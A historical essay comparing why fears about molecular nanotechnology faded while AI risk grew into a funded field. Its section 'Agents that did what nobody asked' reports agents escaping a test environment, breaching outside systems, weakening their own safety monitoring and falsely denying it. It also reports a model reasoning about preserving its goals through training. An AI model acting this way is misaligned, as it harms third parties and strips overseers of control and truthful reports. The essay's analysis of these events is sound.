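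The NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had backed the bill. Its spokesman, Mark Modzelewski, said in an interview that neither the "legitimate scientific community" nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*). Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) warned that people might be taken by surprise if both the promise and the danger were not studied.

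In the same Act, Congress also required the Council to consider whether self-replicating machines, and their release into natural environments, called for standards or safeguards. It asked for this advice even though it had dropped the question of whether such machines could be built. The list of subjects also included the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence.

The change of wording did not entirely work. Modzelewski doubted that the Council would look at molecular manufacturing, but its 2006 review covered the subject in four pages and recommended funding experiments. The exclusion from funding was more effective. Adam Keiper later complained in The New Atlantis that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even for the exploratory experiments the Council had recommended.

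IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* accepted that the back-room politics might be real, but doubted that a lack of money explained the lack of experiments. American politics can't explain why other countries didn't build an assembler. Researchers in Japan and Britain were doing relevant experiments in the 2000s, and none came close to building one.

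Phoenix told GiveWell that scientists working on APM began to face limits on their careers in the mid-1990s. He blamed scepticism about the idea, and also leaders of the Initiative and the NanoBusiness Alliance who feared that talk of danger would cost them funding. The Initiative did not exist until 2000, so scepticism must have caused most of the career limits in the 1990s.

### Joy, Crichton and the Prince of Wales

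Joy's article reached readers about two months after Clinton's speech. According to Granqvist and Laurila, nanoscience researchers at first dismissed it. By November 2000 they had begun to fight back, and the biophysicist Steven Block told *Science* that the research community "needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe". Fear of "Frankenfoods" had recently turned many Europeans against genetically modified crops, an example of what public distrust could do.

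The alarm spread far beyond the readers of *Wired*. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of tiny machines that escapes from a laboratory, had a first printing of 1.58 million copies. A related article appeared in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with a circulation of 36 million. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, published a critical report that drew on Drexler's fears. Many people, including Prince Charles, then publicly expressed concern about grey goo.

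Concern about nanotechnology reached Congress in 2003. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reported that the House of Representatives debated its bill for almost three hours that May, mostly about nanotechnology's possible effects on society. The House then authorised $2.4 billion over three years. Long-term dangers had dominated the April hearing, where Ray Kurzweil testified alongside Peterson. The dangers discussed included machines that would exceed human intelligence and escape human control, so Congress was hearing about AI risk as part of a debate about nanotechnology.

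In December 2003 the Initiative held a large workshop on nanotechnology's effects on society, and no futurists took part. The workshop report covered the risks of nanomaterials, unequal access to the technology and the need for better education. Scientists had been steering attention towards the possible toxicity of tiny particles, which laboratories could already test. Granqvist and Laurila found that the older image persisted among the wider public, so although the futurists lost their influence on policy that year, some people were still afraid.

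The timing suggests that public alarm led scientists to attack an idea that most of them had previously ignored. The Foresight Institute goes further, claiming that Richard Smalley declared Drexler's proposal impossible in 2001 because he feared that Joy's warnings threatened government funding. But Granqvist and Laurila count Smalley's written testimony to Congress in 1999, before Joy's article, among scientists' public dismissals of the idea.

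Smalley had spoken at the Foresight Institute's conferences in 1995 and 1997, and he later said that Drexler's ideas had inspired him to enter the field. The money at stake may have contributed to his change of tone, but the dates alone are not enough to establish that, and his motives have no bearing on whether his chemistry was right.

Alarm alone was also not enough to make scientists respond. For most of the 1990s, newspaper coverage of nanotechnology consisted largely of reviews of science fiction, much of it grim, and scientists let it pass. They had much more to lose once Congress was funding a national programme under the same name. The alarm and the funding are therefore hard to separate as causes, since each made the other matter more.

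Still, scientists can shut out a rival group even when they have no national programme to protect. In a 2017 Open Philanthropy study of how new fields grow, Luke Muehlhauser compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Advocates of both wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and spoke dismissively of scientists in the nearest established field, who then kept them out. By one cryonicist's account, biologists who studied freezing blocked cryonics advocates from joining their professional societies and threatened to boycott a company that supplied cryonicists with storage vessels.

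Muehlhauser wasn't sure any of this made much difference, because doubts about whether the two technologies would work might fully explain their slow growth. But Fight Aging!'s *Learning From the Slow Acceptance of Molecular Manufacturing* (2006) quotes a similar list by Phoenix. Drexler had written a popular book, coined a catchy name for a horrifying scenario and spoken in favour of cryonics, so a chemist in the 1990s could easily have found reasons to dislike the subject without reading *Nanosystems*.

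### The originators change their message

The Foresight Institute responded by changing what it talked about. In January 2004 Peterson told readers of its newsletter to expect more emphasis on beneficial uses. She and Drexler both said they needed to play down self-replication for people to take them seriously. In October 2005 the institute relaunched itself with the mission of ensuring "the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", and added nearer-term applications to its work.

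Drexler's June 2004 article was part of the same effort. In it, he explained that he had described a worst case in 1986 because he feared people would be too taken with benefits such as curing cancer to think about the dangers. He had not expected "swarms of self-replicating nanobugs" to dominate the public picture of the technology, but he still thought leaving out the risks would have been irresponsible.

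Asked what he would have done differently, he said he would have chosen a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which would have attracted less attention. He would also have started sooner to describe desktop factories instead of machines modelled on living things, so that readers pictured a bulky appliance with a fan and small rubber feet. He noted that researchers studying molecular manufacturing had begun discarding small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier, so the design that alarmed the public in 2003 was one that specialists had largely dropped.

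Drexler's explanation for the hostility was milder than Hall's, since it did not require a plan to steal a rival's grants. He wrote that researchers in almost unrelated fields had taken up the word "nanotechnology", and that their efforts to escape the association with grey goo had led to "false scientific denials" of his original ideas. The abstract of "Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding" (Drexler, 2004) describes a coalition of researchers who misunderstood the basis of the idea, distrusted its promise and feared public concern about its dangers.

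This change of message came too late to have started the decline in policy circles. By the time Peterson announced it, the futurists had already missed the December 2003 workshop and lost their feasibility study, and Granqvist and Laurila treat it as a response to scientists' attacks. It probably helped prevent a revival, because a journalist who wanted to write about grey goo after 2004 would have found the idea's inventor dismissing it.

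Drexler's 2004 article had less effect on specialists. Bostrom had already ranked a nanotechnology accident well below deliberate misuse in 2002, partly because he thought careful engineering could prevent it. The 2008 survey put the risk from nanotechnology weapons at ten times the risk from accidents, which fits the same reasoning. Drexler had never withdrawn his warning about weapons, and the survey still rated that risk as high as the risk from AI.

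### Slow science and the pull of AI

Jones thinks progress was slow mainly because the science is hard, though he accepts that ambitious, uncertain projects struggle to get funding. He also rejects the complaint that nobody worked on Drexler's ideas, arguing that ordinary experiments in nanoscience bear directly on the proposals in *Nanosystems*. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress had stalled because researchers did not agree on whether the technology was feasible or how to pursue it.

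The difficulty of the science can't explain why American policy changed so quickly. Assemblers were as hard to build in 1999 as in 2003, yet in 1999 scientists were willing to benefit from some of the excitement about them. No experiment in between showed that assemblers were impossible. The Japanese experiments with single silicon atoms, from the same year as the dropped feasibility study, even modestly supported Drexler's position.

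Difficulty does help explain the later change among specialists in catastrophic risk. Nobody built even a crude programmable assembler between 2008 and 2022, and by then both of Drexler's suggested dates, 2004 and 2014, had passed. Someone who gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of ending humanity by 2100 had good reason to lower that figure as years passed without a prototype. The delay also made the problem less urgent, whatever its eventual size.

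These specialists could work on AI instead. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he knew of no technical research agenda for making APM safe, of the kind that already existed for AI. Open Philanthropy also wrote in its review that policy research might have little effect until experts agreed more on whether and when the technology could work. A donor or young researcher who took both risks seriously would therefore have found more to do about AI.

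80,000 Hours gives another reason to put AI first. If AI automated research, it might produce molecular manufacturing much sooner, but it would also transform the world, perhaps so much that earlier work on nanotechnology would no longer apply. Anyone who expects AI to arrive first can therefore believe that nanotechnology is dangerous and still work only on AI.

AI could have drawn attention away from nanotechnology after 2008, but that would not explain the earlier change in Washington. In 2003 AI risk was still a minor theme in a hearing about nanotechnology, so it can hardly have been the cause. Even for the later period, the rankings cannot show whether people left nanotechnology for AI or whether newcomers chose AI from the start.

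### Losing interest without a refutation

Interest in Drexler's proposal collapsed without anyone having refuted it. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted published proof that APM was feasible or infeasible. The argument that manufacturers would prefer fixed factories did weaken the case for the accident scenario. Nobody made a comparable argument against the warning about cheap weapons, and 80,000 Hours still included it among the risks in 2022.

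Other kinds of nanotechnology succeeded, which makes the difference easy to miss. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, a recent essay, puts the Initiative's total funding since 2001 at a little over $45 billion and credits nanoscale science with better screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Its author, who studied nanotechnology and initially sided with Drexler, concludes that Smalley had the stronger case because the useful products came from chemistry, not tiny machines.

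Those products weaken Drexler's argument that competition would force people to build assemblers, though they don't show that assemblers can't work. Companies found profitable uses for ordinary nanoscale chemistry, so they had less reason to spend decades on a machine that might fail.

Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours partly justified giving the subject little attention by saying they expected to see warning signs. That is a sensible reason to wait if somebody is watching for the signs, but Snodin estimated that hardly anyone was. Phoenix was also less sure that there would be signs. He thought a government could develop the technology secretly in as little as ten years, and could avoid notice by hiring competent scientists who were not famous enough for their absence to be noticed.

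80,000 Hours gave the formation of commercial research groups as an example of a warning sign. That is a weak sign by itself, since Zyvex already hoped to build assemblers in 2000. The carbon-placing experiments at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa are a much stronger one.

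## How did AI risk outlive its own failed dates and become a field?

Fear of nanotechnology was one of the early reasons for trying to build a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed in an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty, that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse it and wanted a greater-than-human intelligence to arrive first. Ben Garfinkel quotes the essay in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). As he understands it, this fear was a substantial part of the case for founding the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

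### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described how to win this race. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He proposed to write a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, then use its improved abilities to redesign itself again. His plan was to bring about the intelligence explosion that Good had described.

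He set the target for AI at 2010 and would have preferred 2005. These dates were his guess at the latest AI could arrive and still come before nanotechnology, and he made clear that they were not the most likely dates for AI. If he was wrong about nanotechnology, his deadline for AI would also be wrong.

A satirical post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, reproduces the odds he gave on a mailing list in 1999, when he thought humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. His most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. On those figures, the war would come at least five years before the AI unless someone sped up AI development.

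Yudkowsky's hurry affected his attitude to caution. In the plan, he advised supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed. In July 1999 another member of the list had called his approach "reckless to the point of being suicidal", since the AI might prefer to use people's atoms for something else. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: IA vs. AI* that he had used almost the same words about trying to slow things down.

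Bostrom made a more careful version of the argument in 2002. He accepted that superintelligence was dangerous, but thought people would have to face those dangers eventually. He argued that developing superintelligence first could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences against them, while developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

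The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. That October, its website carried a forecast that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", though the date depended heavily on funding. By the end of 2020, the institute had not built such an AI, and the nanotechnology that the AI was supposed to precede had not arrived either.

### From building AI to controlling it

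Concern about AI survived these dates partly because Yudkowsky had changed his mind about where the danger lay. In 2000 the Singularity Institute's staff wrote that they expected their AI to be friendly, and that the institute would not exist if they thought otherwise. They soon made friendliness a subject of research. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* includes an announcement in which Yudkowsky lists "Friendly AI (goal architectures for benevolence)" among the Singularity Institute's work.

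He later disowned everything he had written before 2003. The main mistake he saw in his early plans, according to Garfinkel, was that they ignored how hard and how important it would be to give an AI the right goals. He didn't give up on building an AI straight away, and in 2005 he was still describing the few brilliant programmers he would need.

In 1999 his argument treated nanotechnology as the danger that AI would protect people from, but by his 2008 paper on global risk it had become a tool that a hostile AI might invent. The warning about AI no longer depended on when people would build nanotechnology, or on any particular date for AI. Not depending on dates helped the warning survive the failed forecasts, but also made it harder to test.

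Very few people were working on AI risk. Peter McCluskey, who had challenged Freitas's heat limit in 2000, recalled that Yudkowsky was still complaining in mid-2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risks from AI, a complaint McCluskey found somewhat plausible. Two years later, in *The AI Safety Landscape*, McCluskey (2016) found a MIRI talk hard to distinguish from one by a researcher with mainstream affiliations. He credited much of the change to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014.

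Bostrom built the book's argument on two claims about goals. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might have goals that gave no weight to people's welfare. He also argued that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including gaining resources, staying in operation and protecting their existing goals. For example, a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would calculate more of them if nobody switched it off. Academics could examine this version of the warning without accepting Yudkowsky's plans or dates.

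Funding for work on AI risk followed. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016 under Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* lists both, including $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for Russell's centre. Open Philanthropy had reviewed atomically precise manufacturing (APM) the year before and given it low priority.

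### Systems to experiment on

The book might have had less effect if AI had still been stuck. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had entered a program called AlexNet in an annual image-recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A training procedure adjusted about 60 million numbers in the program, a little at a time, to improve its answers, so nobody had to write rules for recognising a dog or a ship. Most AI researchers soon adopted this method, called deep learning.

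It also gave safety researchers something to study. MIRI's 2014 research agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, consisted mostly of mathematical questions about idealised reasoners, such as how to design a machine that would let people correct it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, posed problems that researchers could study in the learning systems of the day. For example, a robot meant to clean a room but rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

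In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested a way to train a program towards a goal that is hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips of the program's behaviour and asked which looked better. A second program learned to predict these judgements, and its predictions served as the first program's reward. About 900 judgements were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Companies later used the same basic method from safety research to turn language models into helpful and commercially valuable chatbots.

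Some of the people who worried about AI were also building it, much as Yudkowsky had planned to. Sam Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to human survival in February 2015 and co-founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, with safety as a stated purpose. Both companies employ many safety researchers while competing to build the systems those researchers worry about.

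### The field in numbers

For a few years AI safety had not much more funding than APM, which received roughly $1 million a year. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) estimated that AI safety received about $6.6 million in 2016. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a single grant of $30 million in 2017, more than four times the 2016 total, and also gave MIRI $3.75 million.

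The best count of people in the field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists organisations and estimates how many full-time staff each had. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives funding figures for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which published it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, and the totals below are sums of its entries.

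| Year | Full-time staff | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | $6.6 million | Farquhar |
| 2022 | About 400 | | McAleese |
| 2024 | | $168 million from one funder | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | About 1,100 | | McAleese |
| 2025 | | About $570 million | Manifund |
| 2026 | | About $1.85 billion expected | Manifund |

The funding figures cover different things, so they show the scale of growth better than its exact rate. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counted only $111.2 million in grants for the whole field in 2024, less than Coefficient Giving later reported for itself alone. Manifund warns that some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The 2026 total includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. Still, the recent increase is too large for double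 counting to explain. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

McAleese's staff numbers are rough estimates, based on team pages, LinkedIn, published research and what he called an intuitive guess. Readers were surprised that he estimated only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. His figures for early years are too high because he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. This gave about 50 people in 2015, but one reader who was there remembered 30 at most. McAleese agreed that his number was too high, so the field has grown faster than the 21% a year he calculated for technical staff.

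Governments joined the field late. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and the European AI Office followed in 2024. McAleese estimated that in 2025 the British institute had about 75 relevant staff, the American institute 10 and the European office 50. Britain's institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

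This growth is not evidence that AI is dangerous, since people can fund work on a mistaken worry. Much of the new money depends on the AI industry's success. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. A fall in AI company valuations could reduce funding for outside scrutiny even if the systems remained just as risky.

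### What happened to the basement

Several parts of the early argument have fared badly. Yudkowsky's plan called for "original, brilliant coding", and the institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, to help with it. Its staff denied that general intelligence would appear "if we simply add enough data or computing power". The developers who built the most capable systems of the 2020s used far more of both. They also needed new ideas, but nobody wrote out the "complete blueprint for a mind" that the institute had promised.

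In a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky still pictured a small team with a few deep insights producing "a brain in a box in a basement". The system would then rewrite its own code and quickly surpass everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* contains the transcript and their blog posts from 2008. This picture was not absurd at the time, since AlexNet had three authors and trained on two graphics cards in under a week. But the systems that followed needed large staffs and data centres costing billions of dollars.

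Hanson had given more weight to computing power and accumulated knowledge, and Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side of the argument fits later progress better. But Hanson didn't foresee deep learning either. He praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, and the project now looks like a dead end.

Drexler's ideas also accounted for much of the expected speed of the takeover. When Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky answered that this sounded right only for the last stage, "after the AI gets nanotechnology". Garfinkel reports that many researchers have since moved away from arguments that depend on a very sudden jump. Others still expect one. People have more chance to notice problems if a system improves more gradually, and a government can find a data centre much more easily than an AI project in a basement.

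A more technical argument has weakened as well. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices satisfy a few rules of consistency acts as if maximising some numerical score. In the 2010s Yudkowsky and others used such theorems to suggest that advanced AI would relentlessly pursue a goal. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour counts as maximising some score, since even a machine that only twitches maximises a score for twitching. The theorem therefore can't show that an AI will pursue a dangerous kind of goal, although training might still produce an AI that does.

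Garfinkel admits that he picked his examples to show Yudkowsky's mistakes, so they aren't a fair record of everything Yudkowsky predicted. They do show that the early writers were wrong about how people would build powerful AI. But deep learning, the method that worked, makes their central worry worse in one respect. Programmers can read a goal they wrote into code, whereas whatever goals a deep learning system has are spread across billions of numbers that researchers are still learning to interpret.

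### Computing power and longer tasks

Moravec's assumption that AI would improve as researchers got more computing power has held up much better than the institute's denial. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations each, at least twenty million times as many as AlexNet.

Epoch found that the computing used to train the leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. Moravec's fastest rate was a doubling every 12 months, but he was measuring how much computing a fixed sum would buy. The computing used for training grew faster because developers also spent more money.

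More computing would matter little if AI systems could only answer short questions. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR tested whether AI systems could do longer work. They timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents, systems that can take many actions in a row to complete an assignment. For each model, they worked out how long a task would take a skilled person if the model had a 50% chance of completing it.

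That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly 50 minutes in early 2025 for the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three more doublings would take it to nearly seven hours by the end of 2026. By then AI systems could often finish software tasks of a day or more, so this extrapolation was about right or slightly too cautious.

The result supports the capability claim more than the hazard claim. METR's tasks had clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real work, and a 50% success rate is a low standard for important work. At 80% reliability, the same model could handle only tasks about a fifth as long. But an agent that can work for hours without supervision can do much more before anyone notices a mistake.

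### Agents that did what nobody asked

By 2026 some of those mistakes had affected outsiders. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in investigators from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days on its premises. Redwood, which according to The Next Web depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, is part of the field that grew up around the warning.

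By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Four days later OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

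These incidents are much better evidence for the warning than anything available in 2000. They show that capable systems sometimes cause harm their makers did not intend, and that the harm can reach other people's computers. We can't tell how often this happens, because one company chose which nineteen cases to publish and we don't know how many tasks its agents carried out. The damage was also limited, and over-persistence in an assigned task would explain many of the cases without any lasting hostile aim. That explanation is not entirely reassuring, because over-persistence is also what goes wrong with Bostrom's solar-system calculator.

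There is less evidence for Bostrom's prediction that an AI would protect its existing goals. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, described a possible example in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). The model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect later models. It seemed to be trying to preserve goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them.

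## What distinguished the two forecasts, and could it have been seen in 2000?

By 2026 researchers could test parts of the warning about AI on working systems, but nobody had an assembler to test. Now that the outcome is known, differences between the two forecasts that seem to explain it are easy to find. A careful reader of Joy's article in 2000 could not have seen some of these differences, and others would have suggested the opposite outcome.

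People who took both warnings seriously have wondered about this too. One commentator, who found the arguments for both technologies logical, asked why Drexler's ideas had faded when Yudkowsky had come to hold much the same position among futurists that Drexler once held. The commentator suggested that assemblers might be impossible, that too few people might have wanted to build them, that rivals might have kept the money away, or that the work might be hard and not yet past the point where progress speeds up. Another commentator guessed that deep learning had made AI feel near and real, while nothing similar had happened in nanotechnology, and doubted that many people had worked out which would come first.

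### A price curve for computing

Moravec had a record of what computing had cost, whereas Drexler had an argument that physics allowed assemblers. Moravec's record was public and came from an industry with no stake in his robots. In the 1990s, the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* put the growth in transistors per chip at about a hundred million times in nearly four decades, while the price range of chips had stayed almost constant. That growth works out to one doubling about every year and a half.

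In 2000, mechanosynthesis had almost no comparable data to plot, because the Japanese experiments with single silicon atoms did not take place until 2003.

Extrapolating from measured curves can also mislead. The National Academies' appendix repeated an industry projection that a single memory chip would hold 64 billion bits by 2010. The largest memory chips on sale in 2010 held about 4 billion, so the projection was four doublings too high. But that error is small compared with the 26 doublings of past growth, and anyone who expected computing to become much cheaper was right.

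The more serious difficulty is that Moravec wanted to predict intelligence, but his curve measured computers. John McCarthy thought AI was short of ideas. In *What is artificial intelligence?*, another version of his *What is AI?* (1999), he reported that most AI researchers also thought the field needed fundamental new ideas.

In 2000, an observer could have known that computing was getting cheaper, but not that this was the right thing to measure when forecasting AI. A sensible reader could have accepted every price in Moravec's paper and still agreed with McCarthy.

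The curve did justify a weaker conclusion, that if computing power was what AI lacked, the shortage would end within a few decades without special effort. Nobody had similar grounds to expect that whatever assemblers lacked would arrive the same way.

### Who would buy half an assembler?

The price of computing kept falling because people kept buying computers, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Gamers paid for much of the equipment that deep learning later needed. In 1999 Nvidia was selling graphics chips to people who wanted better-looking games, and in 2012 AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics cards made for the same market.

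AI products also earned money while they were still a long way from human intelligence. By the late 1990s, banks were using a neural network developed at AT&T to read millions of cheques a day, and anyone with a home computer could buy software that took dictation.

An assembler that only partly works is much harder to sell. In his conversation with GiveWell, Phoenix described an early stage in which tiny motors would let people build things about a thousandth of a millimetre across. He thought this stage might last five to ten years. The machines could organise billions of molecules a second, which is far too slow to make anything large.

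In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler described a more useful first product, a device made of biological molecules that would work in liquid and build other molecular structures, rather like a 3D printer. Light would control its motors, which would move in steps of about a nanometre. The device might make tiny packages that enter a living cell, detect which genes are active and respond accordingly.

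But Drexler expected early versions of his printer to matter less than ordinary work in synthetic biology. He accepted that existing techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, could in principle achieve the same medical results, though he thought the printer would shorten development time. A drug company would therefore be comparing an unbuilt machine with methods its staff already used. Drexler also thought the later stages needed the kind of large, coordinated engineering project that small university laboratories don't run.

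Some technologies on Drexler's route could be sold, but the businesses selling them could grow without taking the next step towards an assembler. Drexler had started from designed proteins, and companies make a great deal of money from engineered insulin, antibodies and enzymes. They also sell scanning microscopes. Zyvex set out to build assemblers but ended up selling laboratory instruments and materials strengthened with carbon nanotubes. A protein drug, for example, needs to work in the body, and making it stiff enough to hold a diamond tool would not improve it.

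AI companies could have gone the same way and kept improving cheque readers indefinitely. They had also lost customers before, when the market for expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) collapsed in the late 1980s. Commercial AI later kept moving in the direction Moravec had forecast because general ability turned out to be valuable in itself. A model that writes better code, follows instructions better and makes fewer mistakes is a better product for almost every buyer.

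A reader in 2000 could have seen most of this. Computers obviously had customers at every level of performance, and anyone could have asked who would pay for an arm that placed a few thousand atoms. Drexler's answer had been competition between countries. That explains why a country might want a finished nanofactory, but not how anyone would pay for several decades of unfinished ones.

### Harm from something people want

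People who build a dangerous AI might have been trying to build a useful one. In Bostrom's example of the solar-system calculator, nobody wanted a disaster. The OpenAI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did far less damage, but their makers had not wanted the break-ins either.

Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that nanotechnology posed no risk of large unintended physical consequences, because it was essentially small-scale chemistry and mechanical devices. Someone could use a nanofactory to make dangerous products, but only deliberately. Phoenix agreed that grey goo "would serve no practical purpose". By contrast, a company developing AI has strong reasons to make it more capable and give it more to do.

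This difference holds for the two accident scenarios, but much less for weapons, which Drexler, Phoenix and Bostrom all considered the greater danger from nanotechnology. Governments want weapons, so a war fought with the products of nanofactories would also result from people building what they wanted, without any malfunction.

Grey goo has no practical purpose, but Phoenix thought somebody would probably try to make it eventually. He was still hopeful in general, because people had left many dangerous uses of biotechnology alone, and because petrol, which might have sounded alarming before it was common, had not become a major threat as an incendiary. Neither example is very reassuring about a technology that could give one person the power of an army.

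An unusually careful reader could have drawn this distinction in 2000, since the ideas behind it were already in print, but hardly anyone did. *Nanosystems* had described fixed factories, Freitas thought accidental replicators very unlikely, and Good had worried about the motives of a useful machine. But Joy had grouped the technologies by their ability to copy themselves, which made robots and assemblers look alike. Even the staff of the new Singularity Institute, who thought about AI every day, expected their own AI to be friendly.

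Even such a reader would have learned little about which technology would arrive, because whether a machine would be dangerous by accident doesn't affect whether chemists can build it.

### Something for safety researchers to study

In January 2015, Drexler told Open Philanthropy that APM had no technical safety agenda like the one for AI. One of the two people he spoke to was Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to the organisation. Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the following year, but nobody published an equivalent for nanofactories.

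The obvious explanation is that AI researchers had systems to experiment on and nanotechnologists did not. A person worried about AI could train a small program, observe it scoring well without doing the intended task, and try to correct it. They could publish the results, and a student could build a career on such work.

But Drexler's reasons were different. Since he saw no danger of a large accident, he thought the main task was to keep people from making weapons. He suggested "restricted" nanofactories that could make only a narrow range of products, and their makers could carefully expand that range over time. Turning one into a general-purpose factory would require tools about as capable as a general-purpose factory. Someone would still have to make sure that only restricted factories were built, and he regarded that as mainly a problem for institutions.

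That view leaves less for a laboratory to do, but still leaves some work. Drexler listed work that could begin before the factories existed, including a design language for molecular devices and computer models of the reactions they would use. With those tools, researchers could have looked for ways to defeat a restricted factory's safeguards before anyone built one, as security experts do with other designs. The safeguards that Freitas and Merkle collected, such as encrypted blueprints and artificial fuels, could have supported a similar programme.

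AI safety research began before there were suitable systems to study. Open Philanthropy cited MIRI's agenda, which dealt with idealised reasoners, as an example of what nanotechnology lacked. A field could therefore start without working systems, though having them made recruitment far easier.

An observer in 2000 who judged the two fields by their technical literature on safety would have wrongly picked nanotechnology as the more promising. The Foresight Institute had just drawn up its safety guidelines, and Freitas had published his calculations about runaway replicators, but nobody had done comparable work on AI.

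### The people who passed on the worry

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, took shape around 2010 and later supplied much of the early money for AI safety. The second commentator on Drexler's decline suggested a founder effect, in which some of the movement's leaders expected AI to arrive before nanotechnology and newcomers may have adopted that view without examining it. The first commentator thought that if the movement had existed in the 1990s, grey goo and nanotechnology wars would have ranked high among its concerns.

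The second claim is very plausible, because Bostrom put misuse of nanotechnology first in 2002 and specialists still rated it level with AI in 2008. The founders' preferences were also not fixed. Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI partly because he feared nanotechnology, and he decided that AI was the greater danger only after he had an organisation.

Drexler's career fits poorly with the founder explanation. He was nanotechnology's best-known advocate, and he spent years in Oxford as a colleague of the philosophers who shaped the movement's view of catastrophic risk. In 2019 he published a long report there, *Reframing Superintelligence*, about how people might develop very capable AI safely.

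Some of the most influential people to become worried about AI did so on their own. Geoffrey Hinton, who developed AlexNet with two colleagues, had spent decades trying to make neural networks work. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and said the abilities of recent models had changed his mind. People like Hinton would probably have become alarmed even if Yudkowsky had never started an institute, though they might have found fewer researchers ready to advise a government.

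Founders therefore help explain why a small group of donors was ready to fund AI safety before most AI researchers were interested, and why so few of those donors examined nanotechnology closely. They explain less well why the group grew so quickly once AI improved.

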